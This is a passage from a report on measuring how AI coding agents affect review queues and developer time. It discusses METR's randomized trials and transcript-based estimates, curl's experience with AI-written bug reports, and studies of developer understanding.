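Even a small reduction in the time people spend on each review can shorten a queue considerably. If an agent cut that time by 10%, the team with 9.5 arrivals a day could review 11.1 changes a day instead of 10, and the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review would fall from two days to 0.6. So a large drop in waiting time doesn't prove that people are doing much less work.

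*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (July 2026) is the largest study of this practice in this report. It examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects that had moved from human review to review assisted by language models, and then by agents. The researchers recorded the order in which people and AI systems joined each discussion. Decisions came faster when agents were involved, especially when an agent started the review or several agents took part. This held both for projects that had adopted AI gradually and for those that had adopted agents rapidly.

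Review quality did not improve along with speed. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* is also an observational study, so projects may have used agents more on changes that were easy to decide. It measures the speed of decisions, not the minutes people spent on them. The results support using an agent to speed up a review, but they give no reason to expect it to catch more faults.

Reviews could get faster while quality falls if people stop checking changes themselves. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, has heard from engineers whose colleagues simply approve a change when the AI reviewer has no real comments. Engineers who still review carefully feel overloaded. These are anecdotes, but they describe how a team could shorten its review queue by leaving faults for someone to repair later.

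Baolin and Harvey recommend giving the AI's comments to the author while the author is still writing the code. If the author fixes a missing test before opening the pull request, the reviewer doesn't have to ask for it. This should save more review time than sending the same comment to both author and reviewer later, although Baolin and Harvey don't report a measured saving.

Teams can also reserve human review for risky changes. Uber's review tool estimates each change's risk and draws developers' attention to the dangerous ones, according to Gergely. Faros recommends that people review security-sensitive and customer-facing code, that agents handle low-risk areas, and that no change be merged without review.

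If the team with 12 arrivals a day let four low-risk changes through on automatic checks alone, people would have eight left to review. The average time would return to half a day if all changes took equally long to review, but low-risk changes are probably quicker. If they took half as long as the others, the remaining eight would take 20% longer than the old average, and capacity would fall to 8.3 changes a day. The queue would become stable, but the average time would be three days.

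Vendors report large savings from sorting changes in this way. Pearson, who works for the vendor LinearB, writes in *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't* that the restaurant company Yum! Brands automated 35.8% of its pull requests with LinearB's tools and saved 321 developer hours a month. Pearson doesn't say how the hours were calculated or whether more faults got through.

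Other delays come from waiting for a particular person. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team at Google spread across time zones. Reviewers there can approve a change on condition that it passes its tests, which avoids 12-hour delays while the author sleeps but saves little or no review effort. The team also attaches an AI-written summary of the risks to every pull request, but Boonstra gives no measurements for the summaries.

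The most common advice is to make changes smaller. Faros recommends this, as do Baolin and Harvey. Small changes are easier for a reviewer to understand and easier for the team to undo if they fail. Suppose a team can review ten changes a day and eight arrive. Splitting every change in half would give 16 arrivals. If each half took half as long to review, capacity would double to 20 and the average time for a piece to get through review would fall to a quarter of a day. But a reviewer has to understand the background to each piece. If each half therefore took 60% as long as the whole, capacity would be only 16.7 and the average time would rise to a day and a half.

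Splitting a large pull request after the work is done can go badly, as Boonstra's team found. She had spent days building a large feature with an agent, and the pull request was too big for any one reviewer to understand. When the team divided it, the first part couldn't merge without the second, the second needed the third, and the third was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. Meanwhile, other developers were changing the same files. By the end of the week the main branch was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole.

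Planning separate changes before the agent started would have been easier. Faros advises teams to write a size limit into the agent's instructions and to make sure each change can pass its tests and go into use on its own. Faros hasn't tested whether such limits shorten reviews, and its data show only that size and delay both rose with AI use.

Gergely says the current solutions "feel more like experiments". He counts replacing much of code review with stronger testing as one of them. A team that does this has to decide how much testing is enough. The study of 207 projects is the best evidence for any of these methods, and it supports only the claim that decisions get faster.

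### Limits on submissions, and what happened to curl

If a team can't raise its review capacity, it can accept fewer changes. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Armin Ronacher compares an overloaded project to a bathtub that fills faster than it drains, so a bigger tub only delays the overflow. The open-source agent project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote. Many changes in such a queue become too outdated to merge, and contributors may have lost interest by the time someone looks at their work.

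Ronacher's example of the alternative is Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't yet trust and sometimes pauses contributions. This leaves fewer pull requests to review, but it also shuts out good work from newcomers. Ronacher gives no figures for how much.

Limits matter most in open source because the submitter and the reviewer usually have separate interests. Inside a company, an engineer who sends colleagues more changes than they can review shares some of the consequences. A stranger who has an agent write a report for a public project can save hours and leave the maintainers to check whether any of it is true.

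The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have dealt with two very different versions of this problem. Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder and a lead developer, has described them in a series of blog posts, including *The pressure* (2026).

In April 2019, curl began paying rewards for reports of security flaws. The programme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 in rewards. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, as people used AI to help write reports of invented or exaggerated flaws. The team then had to examine more than 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, up from fewer than seven. Stenberg writes that false reports sometimes took a long time to disprove.

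The maintainers tried several ways to limit the reports. According to LWN, a news site for the Linux and free-software community, they added a form that required people to declare any use of AI. The form worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming had some effect but didn't stop the reports.

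At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards and moved its reporting from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to GitHub. The number of reports dropped substantially. Stenberg acknowledged that the move might have contributed, so the drop doesn't show how much of an effect ending the rewards had. GitHub's reporting system didn't suit the team, and on March 1 curl went back to taking reports on HackerOne, still without rewards.

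Curl was unusual even then. HackerOne's figures showed a sharp rise in reports to curl over the previous year, while reports to comparable open-source programmes such as Ruby, Node and Rails stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg also said that curl hadn't had the same trouble with pull requests. According to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

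The problem changed around March 2026, when reports began arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate, or more than one a day on average. Their quality was also higher than ever before. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. No vulnerability found in the previous few years had been rated above medium severity.

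Good reports can take more of a maintainer's time than bad ones. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, somebody has to judge how serious it is, write a fix, trace when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss it with the person who reported it. AI has cut the time needed to find flaws, but maintainers still do most of this work. Stenberg now spends almost all of his working days on these reports, and his week has grown longer than its usual 50 hours or so. He writes that he may soon have to cut his hours.

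The earlier limits would do harm here because they would turn away true reports, leaving known flaws in software that almost everyone uses. When reports are false, turning them away does the project no harm apart from the occasional mistake. Stenberg wants more of the companies that depend on curl to pay for support, so that the project can hire developers to share the work.

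## Randomized trials of whether AI saves developers time

A randomized trial can estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, which company records can't show. The trial randomly assigns which developers may use AI, or on which tasks they may use it, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

The first trials tested tools that suggest code while the developer types. Becker and colleagues' summary of the results is strongly positive. In a 2023 trial, developers with GitHub Copilot wrote a basic web server 56% faster. Paradis and colleagues ran a trial at Google in 2024 and found that AI made developers 21% faster on a coding task. In field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, Cui and colleagues found that Copilot increased output, measured in pull requests, by 26%.

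Google timed developers on an artificial task, while the Copilot field experiments counted pull requests, which don't measure effort. The two results are therefore not directly comparable, though they are similar in size because someone who needs 21% less time per task can finish 27% more tasks in the same hours.

Code completion tools need much less supervision than agents that are delegated a whole task. The developer spends almost no time directing the tool or waiting for it, and loses only seconds reading and ignoring a wrong suggestion, which is a few lines long. Time savings from completion tools are therefore weak evidence of how much time agents save.

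### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR tested newer tools on real work by 16 developers who contributed regularly to open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. They could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 tasks, and had to work without generative AI on the other 110. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They usually recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took, including any changes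 made after review.

Developers described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it, so they couldn't make AI look faster by splitting the task into three afterward. Each developer also did some tasks with AI allowed and others without it, which removes much of the effect of differences in skill.

The average task took 34% longer with AI than without. Part of that was bad luck, because the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. METR adjusted for this with a regression that looks roughly like this:

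log(actual time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI)

The variable AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 if not, and the effect on time is e^b − 1. After the adjustment, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The slowdown could therefore have been negligible, but a large saving is very unlikely for these developers and tasks.

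### Believed and measured speed

Almost everyone had expected the opposite. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result and offered them money for accuracy. The last column below applies each percentage to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
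| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

The developers could usually tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and experience during the study barely changed their minds.

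Developers can misjudge whether AI saves them time because they do each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never find out how long it would have taken the other way. Some developers also told METR that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

The mistaken belief probably contributed to the slowdown. Developers could skip AI on any task where it didn't help, so if they had known when it was slowing them down, they should have lost very little time. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among the likely causes for this reason.

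Correcting every developer's estimate by the same 39 percentage points would be wrong, because the gap comes from 16 people using tools that are now old. People who know about the gap may also adjust their estimates for it. In METR's 2026 survey of AI users, METR staff estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work than any other group did, probably because they had the earlier finding in mind.

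### Where the extra time went

In the labelled screen recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when they used AI. They spent more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, those shares come to about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and 5 of waiting. Together they nearly equal the 19-minute slowdown, so whatever time the developers saved on coding and searching must have gone into prompting, idle time and other activities. This calculation is rough because the shares come from a subset of the tasks.

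Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. This figure counts each attempt separately, so it differs from p, the chance of acceptance in the time balance. A developer might reject two attempts and accept a third on the same task. But they still had to look at each attempt they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted all the changes and did the work by hand.

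Developers also spent time on the AI code they accepted. Three quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. All said they modified it at least sometimes. Complaints included code that didn't follow the project's conventions and odd changes the AI had made to unrelated parts of the program, which the developer then had to find and remove.

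### Objections to the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the result. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other nine. Because the study had so few developers, most comparisons between subgroups are weak, and they warn against relying on any one of them.

Critics often object that the developers didn't know the tool well enough. Fifteen of the 16 had used AI tools such as ChatGPT, but only seven had used Cursor. METR replies that it gave them basic training, that those with Cursor experience were slowed about as much as the rest, and that there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This makes simple unfamiliarity an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out gains that take longer to learn, since 50 hours is little more than a week of full-time work.

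The developers' expertise is a better objection, and METR largely accepts it. AI slowed them more on familiar kinds of tasks and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. Someone with five years on a project has little to gain from an assistant that knows less about it. One participant compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where to make a change. Another, who was using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

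The result therefore shouldn't be generalized to new projects or unfamiliar code. It still applies to a lot of ordinary work, since many professional developers maintain the same large code base for years.

Several developers said they used AI more than they normally would because they were in a study about AI. METR concludes that the slowdown was similar for people who reported normal use and those who reported experimenting or using AI as much as possible. But the caption to the paper's chart describes a greater slowdown in the second group, so overuse may well explain part of the effect.

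Developers may also have done more work when they could use AI, but there is little evidence that this explains the slowdown. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use it, although a difference that large could easily arise by chance in such a small sample. Longer code isn't necessarily more useful, and developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed less than the others.

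The trial's most obvious limitation now is that the models it tested are several generations old, which makes it poor evidence about current agents. Becker and colleagues wrote that more reliable AI could speed up the same developers on the same projects, and that their result did not predict otherwise. The finding about mistaken beliefs may last longer, because it depends more on people than on models.

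### The follow-up that began in August 2025

METR soon tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial with 57 developers, 143 code bases and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR again flipped a coin for each task, but it paid $50 an hour, and many developers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

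| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a saving, but both intervals include zero. The change among returning developers is still striking, because their interval overlaps with the first trial's only between +2% and +9%. Better tools may explain the change, or the developers who returned and the tasks they brought may have differed from those in the first trial.

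METR (2026) concluded that its data did not reliably show how much time AI saves. More developers than before said they wouldn't do half of their work without AI, even though METR paid them and let them choose the tasks. Those who refused tended to expect the most from AI. If their expectations were right, the trial lost the people who save the most time, and its estimate of the savings is too low.

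Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Such tasks would have shown the largest time savings, so leaving them out also makes the estimate too low.

Leaving out a fairly small share of developers' work can change the estimated saving a great deal. For example, developers might withhold a fifth of their work, measured in unaided hours, and AI might cut the time for that part by 70%. If the saving on the rest is 4%, as for the new participants, the saving on all their work is about 17%. But some of that extra saving would come from task substitution, because it would be on features that nobody would have spent 20 hours building by hand.

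Both arguments assume that people know where AI helps them most. The first trial casts doubt on that, although developers can be wrong about the average effect and still be right about which tasks gain more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by an outside analyst, TFD (2026), tested this on METR's published data. AI saved 12% of developers' time on tasks where they had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This supports METR's reasoning, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and didn't calculate the uncertainty.

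TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing work. The overall saving in the data was 6%, and the developer who gained most had an estimated saving of 25%. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing developers gained at least as much as that one person, which gave an overall saving of about 20%. This was a deliberately high scenario rather than a best guess. METR thinks selection affects a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias.

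The pay cut could bias the estimate in either direction. METR thinks it probably contributed to the refusals, in which case it lowers the estimated saving for the same reason. But lower pay could also drive away busy or senior developers, regardless of how they feel about AI. The first trial suggests that experts gain less on code they know, so losing them would make the estimated saving too high.

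Some developers also left unfinished some of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mainly gave up on long tasks, the remaining tasks in the group without AI would be unusually quick, making AI look less useful than it was.

### Whose minutes count when agents run in parallel

The time records became less reliable as developers started working on other tasks while an agent ran. Suppose an agent works for 60 minutes, during which its user spends 15 minutes directing it and checking the result, and 45 on a second task. Reporting 60 minutes for the first task would make AI look much too slow, while forgetting several short checks and reporting only 10 would make it look too fast.

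The error can also affect the comparison group. If the developer can't use AI on the second task, each interruption from the agent makes that task take longer. The trial would then count some of the time spent supervising the agent as time spent working without AI, and would overstate the time saved.

METR doesn't estimate which of these errors is larger, and considers them less serious than the missing developers and tasks. It also can't say how differences in quality affect the result. With AI, some developers wrote code of a different quality, or a different amount of documentation and tests. Time alone overstates the saving when a faster task has fewer tests, and overstates the loss when a slower one has much better documentation.

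Together, the known biases probably make the measured saving too low, and METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound. Based on conversations with participants, METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of that increase. The trial makes a repeat of the 19% slowdown unlikely, but it doesn't establish that AI saves developers 4% or 18% of their time, and the true saving could be much larger than either figure.

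### Faster work and weaker understanding

Even an accurate measurement of the time one task takes can miss time lost on later tasks. An agent may save time now by leaving the developer with less understanding of the change, which could make it slower to extend or repair later.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this with 54 computer science students. Each had up to 50 minutes to build a small web game based on tic-tac-toe but with a larger board. The researchers randomly gave half the students an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the program themselves.

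Students who used the agent finished the game faster and met more of its requirements. All the students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the pieces included in the questions.

| Question about the student's own code | Correct, agent users | Correct, chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent pieces is yours? | 59% | 96% |
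| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Someone guessing would get the second question right half the time, so the agent's users barely recognised their own code. However, this question is partly a test of memory, because the two versions did the same thing and someone who hasn't typed a line has less reason to remember its exact form. The question about purpose is better evidence of a loss in understanding. The two groups did equally well on the last question, which is probably the closest to what a reviewer needs to know.

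The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game, with only the restricted chatbot to help. After adjustment for background knowledge, students who had used the agent met about 4 percentage points more of the new requirements. The interval ran from 16 points fewer to 24 more, so the result is not evidence of a real difference in either direction.

Balepur and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Using a statistical model, they estimate that the agent's users gained about 18 points from starting with better code and lost about 20 points from understanding it less well. The explanation is plausible, but only the tool was randomly assigned, so students who understood their code better may also have been better at the second task for other reasons.

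The agent saved the students time at first and left them with better code to build on, but it gave them no clear advantage or disadvantage on the next task, which they had to do largely by hand. The loss of understanding could accumulate over a longer project, but a session of about two hours is too short to show this.

The students' scores seem to depend on how they used the agent. Those who accepted changes file by file scored about 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who sent another prompt and let the changes through. The first group also had somewhat more background knowledge, so their reviewing doesn't explain the whole difference. They still scored below the average of the students who wrote the code themselves.

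The students' game was a small, new program, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The chatbot used for comparison was also unusually weak. It refused to debug the students' code, and one student called it useless. The experiment may therefore overstate how much time an agent saves compared with an ordinary chatbot.

Experienced developers can have the same problem. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, watched ten of them use GitHub Copilot's agent on an unfamiliar web application for up to two and a quarter hours. For eight, the quality of the result matched how well they could explain it. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and the other passed few but explained the code well. The groups that most often asked the agent to check its own work also spent the least time testing it themselves. The study had ten participants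 and no comparison group, so it shows only that how well code works can differ from how well its developer understands it.

### Why the results are hard to compare

The trials measured different things, so a tool could do well in one and badly in another without any of them being wrong.

Results also tend to look better when they rest on people's impressions. Wittig and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and classified 167 results on productivity as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. Of the results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative, compared with 55% and 14% of those based on objective measurements. METR's trial found the same kind of gap between perception and measurement within a single group of people.

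Some of the gap may come from the wording of surveys. Someone who disagrees with the statement "my productivity has improved" may mean that it has stayed the same or got worse. Counting results also treats large and small effects alike, and several of the 167 results can come from the same study. The proportions are useful as a warning about perceptions, but they don't measure how much time AI saves.

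Most studies also include little information about the conditions that may have affected their results. Across the 27 that explicitly examined productivity, Wittig and colleagues found 44 factors that might have influenced the findings, such as experience and task difficulty. Only 15 of the 27 discussed any of these factors, and the typical study discussed one. Of the 44 factors, 21 appeared only in METR's trial. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the results of two trials differ because of the tool, the people or the tasks.

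Thirty-four of the 45 studies took measurements on only one occasion, so they could record how quickly someone produced a change but not the repairs that became necessary a month later.

### A trial that could answer the question now

Trials that compare working with and without AI are hard to run, mainly because the people who use agents most no longer want to work without them. Researchers can compare two AI models instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) reports a pilot of this kind. Participants had to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speedup.

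This design solves several of the earlier problems. Everyone did the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI. Everyone had an AI model, which should make refusals less likely. The limit applied to active human time.

But the pilot doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working unaided. If a person using Opus 4.6 needed 90% of the unaided time, a further 1.8-fold speedup would reduce that to 50%. If they needed 120%, the same speedup would reduce it to 67%. The result also comes from a single task, which suits an agent well because the agent can measure after every change whether the script has become faster.

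A trial can give its comparison group a weaker AI tool instead of no AI. Balepur and colleagues used their restricted chatbot partly because participants in other studies had secretly used AI when they weren't supposed to. Developers might also accept a weaker tool for a day more readily than a complete ban. The trial would then understate how much time AI saves if the weaker tool helps, and overstate it if the tool wastes time.

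Observational studies don't require anyone to give up AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in companies that had just adopted a tool with the change in other companies over the same period. They found that both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but that the gains didn't fully carry over to the companies' output. The method works only if the companies would have developed similarly without the tools, and it can't measure how long people spend reading an agent's work.

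METR has considered choosing at random which developers may use AI for all their tasks. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. The estimate would also be less precise, because differences between developers would no longer cancel out.

Randomizing whole weeks for each developer looks like a better compromise. Thirty developers over eight weeks would provide 240 weeks to compare, about as many as the tasks in METR's first trial. The developers would plan every week's work before learning in which weeks they could use agents. They would record their active time for the whole week instead of dividing it between tasks, so it wouldn't matter how many agents they ran at once. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and both changes would help keep developers from dropping out.

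Such a trial would also need to count the time colleagues spend on review, and have independent reviewers judge the finished work without knowing how the developer produced it. A follow-up some weeks later could measure repairs to the code and test whether the developers can still explain it. If the trial tested understanding right after the work, both groups would need to have spent the same amount of time with the code. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which compares two interfaces for the same coding agent, ensures this by giving everyone 15 minutes per task and having those who finish early read the code until time is up.

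Weekly randomization also has weaknesses. Developers could quietly save difficult work for weeks when they have agents, and code from one week would affect work in the next. This design also excludes anyone who won't work a week without AI at any pay. A trial can still include those people by comparing one agent with another, or close supervision with light supervision, and measuring which takes less of their time for work of the same quality.

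## Estimates of time saved from work records and surveys

METR's second trial had trouble recruiting heavy AI users, but these people still leave records of the work they do with AI. A researcher can estimate how long that work would have taken without AI and compare it with the time the person spent. This costs much less than a trial, but the time without AI is always a guess, usually made by an AI model.

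### How METR turned transcripts into time savings

METR tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it calculated a time savings factor:

Time savings factor = estimated unaided time for the finished work / human time spent with AI

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) had made the same comparison for 100,000 chatbot conversations. The median time saving was 84%, a speedup of about six times.

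METR measured human time by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed a message to any agent. Messages at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31 therefore count as 20 minutes.

To estimate the unaided time, GPT-4o first summarised the agent's actions in each transcript, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then sorted the user's requests into successes and failures, and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need for the successful ones. It counted a request as a failure if the user sent a message such as "that's wrong", and as a success if the user moved on to a new topic without complaint.

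Time spent on failed requests, abandoned features and setting up agents counts toward the person's time but adds nothing to the unaided time. Suppose a developer is active in 18 ten-minute windows, or three hours, and the agent builds a feature that would take ten hours by hand but fails at a second task. Dividing the unaided time by the person's time gives a factor of 10/3, or about 3.3, even if one of the three hours went to the failed task.

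METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members made 26 of these from their own transcripts, and one made the other eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. On average, GPT-5's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale.

METR notes that software developers' forecasts had a correlation of only 0.67 with tracked working times in Tamkin and McCrory's data. But METR compared a model's guesses with people's guesses, not with tracked times. Correlation also can't reveal a constant error, since a model that doubled every human estimate would still have a correlation of 1.

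### Results for seven people

The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, allowing for variation between days. The table gives METR's central estimate for each person. The last column multiplies that factor by the person's daily hours to estimate roughly how many hours their work on an average active day would have taken without AI.

| Person | Main agents running at once, on average | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time savings factor | Implied unaided hours a day |
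|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 132 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 26 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 20 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 8 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3 |

Person A was active on 26 days, so these figures imply about 3,400 hours of unaided work in January, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. It is hard to believe that the person would otherwise have had to do that much. Even halving GPT-5's estimates would leave about ten months of full-time work.

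Person A works very differently from the others. He often has more than ten terminal sessions open, writes detailed plans and checking instructions in advance, and sometimes leaves agents running for one to three hours while he starts others. Across the seven people, time-savings factors were also higher on days with more agents running.

Running more agents at once probably explains part of A's lead. Dividing each factor by the number of main agents gives 5.0 for A and 2.0 for G, which shrinks the gap from 5.5-fold to 2.5-fold. This adjustment is crude, because METR averaged the number of agents over the time when agents were active, not the time when the person was active. A's tasks may also have suited agents better, and METR doesn't claim that running more agents caused the savings.

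### Why METR calls the factor a soft upper bound

METR believes the true gain in productivity is substantially lower than these factors, mainly because people use agents for work they would not otherwise have done. One staff member judged that 3.5 of eight pull requests were work of this kind, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight unaided. If that share held for someone with a factor of 5, and the extra work were worthless, the factor would fall to 2.65.

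The transcripts also leave out every task that people chose to do without Claude Code. People presumably expected less help with those tasks, so the average time saved across all their work should be lower.

GPT-5 estimated how long a generic experienced engineer would take, but people mostly work on what they know best. If a job would take the generic engineer five hours and a specialist three, and the specialist does it in one with an agent, the method gives a speedup of 5 instead of the actual 3.

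The model's time estimates also seem too high. In most of the 34 checks, they were longer than the human's. The model tends to count a task as successful when the user quits without complaining, and because it processes each transcript separately, it can include work that the user undid in the next session.

METR asked several staff members at the end of the day how much faster Claude Code had made them. Every answer was below the calculated factor, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. This is good evidence that the factors are too high, since developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed. But METR's staff know about that trial and may have lowered their answers to compensate.

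The bound is soft because some errors could make it too low. For instance, a person might save even more time with AI tools that left no transcript, though METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

### Review that the windows miss

The ten-minute windows also miss silent reading, colleagues' reviews and later repairs. METR doesn't list these omissions among its study's limitations, but Tamkin and McCrory say their method can't count time spent checking Claude's work outside the conversation.

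Person C spent 3.9 hours with Claude Code on work estimated to take about 20 hours unaided, a time-saving factor of 5.1. One more hour a day of silent reading would reduce that factor to 4.0. A colleague's review counts against the agent only if it takes longer than reviewing handwritten code would have.

The error can be much larger for a single task. In METR's most extreme transcript, which had a factor of 196, the user, person A, sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated the work at 785 minutes, so the human time must have been about four minutes. (For single transcripts, METR divided each window among the sessions the user was active in.) Reading the evaluation could easily take another 30 minutes, which would lower the factor to 23.

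The windows can also overstate human time, for example when a message is a one-word approval. For short turns, this overcount may well be the larger error, because most reading happens between messages only a few minutes apart. The review time that the windows miss matters more for long runs with few messages. These runs also have the highest time-savings factors, so the largest savings in the data are the least reliable.

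### From a faster task to a working day

When AI speeds up only some of a person's tasks, their whole day's work speeds up by less than those tasks do. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code, four times as fast as without AI, and four hours in meetings, which AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings four, so the researcher has done 20 hours of work in eight, a speedup of 2.5 times.

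Suppose the researcher spent half of each eight-hour day coding and the other half in meetings before AI arrived, and still does the same work. Coding now takes one hour instead of four, while meetings still take four. The day's work takes five hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.6 times.

"Half the day" means different things in the two calculations. In the first, coding takes half of the hours worked with AI, and would account for 16 of the 20 hours, or 80%, that the same work would take without AI. In the second, coding is half of the work in the original day, before AI. A researcher who moves from the second case to the first spends the three hours saved on more coding and holds no more meetings than before.

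Neither figure measures value. If value is the square root of coding output times other output, as in METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests, the gain is the square root of 4, or 2. The differences grow quickly as coding gets faster:

| Speedup on coding | Gain on the old work | Gain in value | Gain on the new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.6x | 2x | 2.5x |
| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 5.5x |
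| 100x | 2.0x | 10x | 50.5x |

Half of the old work takes as long as before, so the gain on that work can't exceed 2x, but the gain on the new work has no limit.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind this ordering. A person has a fixed amount of time, each task takes a known amount of it, and the person chooses the most valuable mix of tasks. With AI, the person could always do the old mix faster, so the gain in value must be at least the gain on the old mix. Before AI, the person could have chosen the new mix but didn't, so some other use of the same hours must have been worth at least as much. The time the new mix would take without AI therefore overstates its value.

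METR warns that people divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, and that the ordering could even reverse if they are wrong.

METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". Examples at METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and completely reworking a project's statistics for one sanity check. Suppose a tool would take 25 hours to build by hand and takes one hour with an agent. The agent speeds up the task by a factor of 25, but the person's choice to build the tool shows only that it was worth about an hour of other work.

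A task can also be useful without being worth the time it would take a person without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes more than 800 fixes by Claude that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but Anthropic had long put off this kind of cleanup, so it evidently didn't think they were worth four years of an engineer's time.

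The same problem affects estimates for the whole economy. By METR's account, Tamkin and McCrory's figures imply a productivity gain of about 17%, because people use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages and save 80% of the time on them. METR thinks this is probably too high. Claude may make translating one paragraph five times as fast, but the calculation applies that saving to all of a professional translator's work, including much that nobody would give to Claude.

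### Workdays of more than 24 hours

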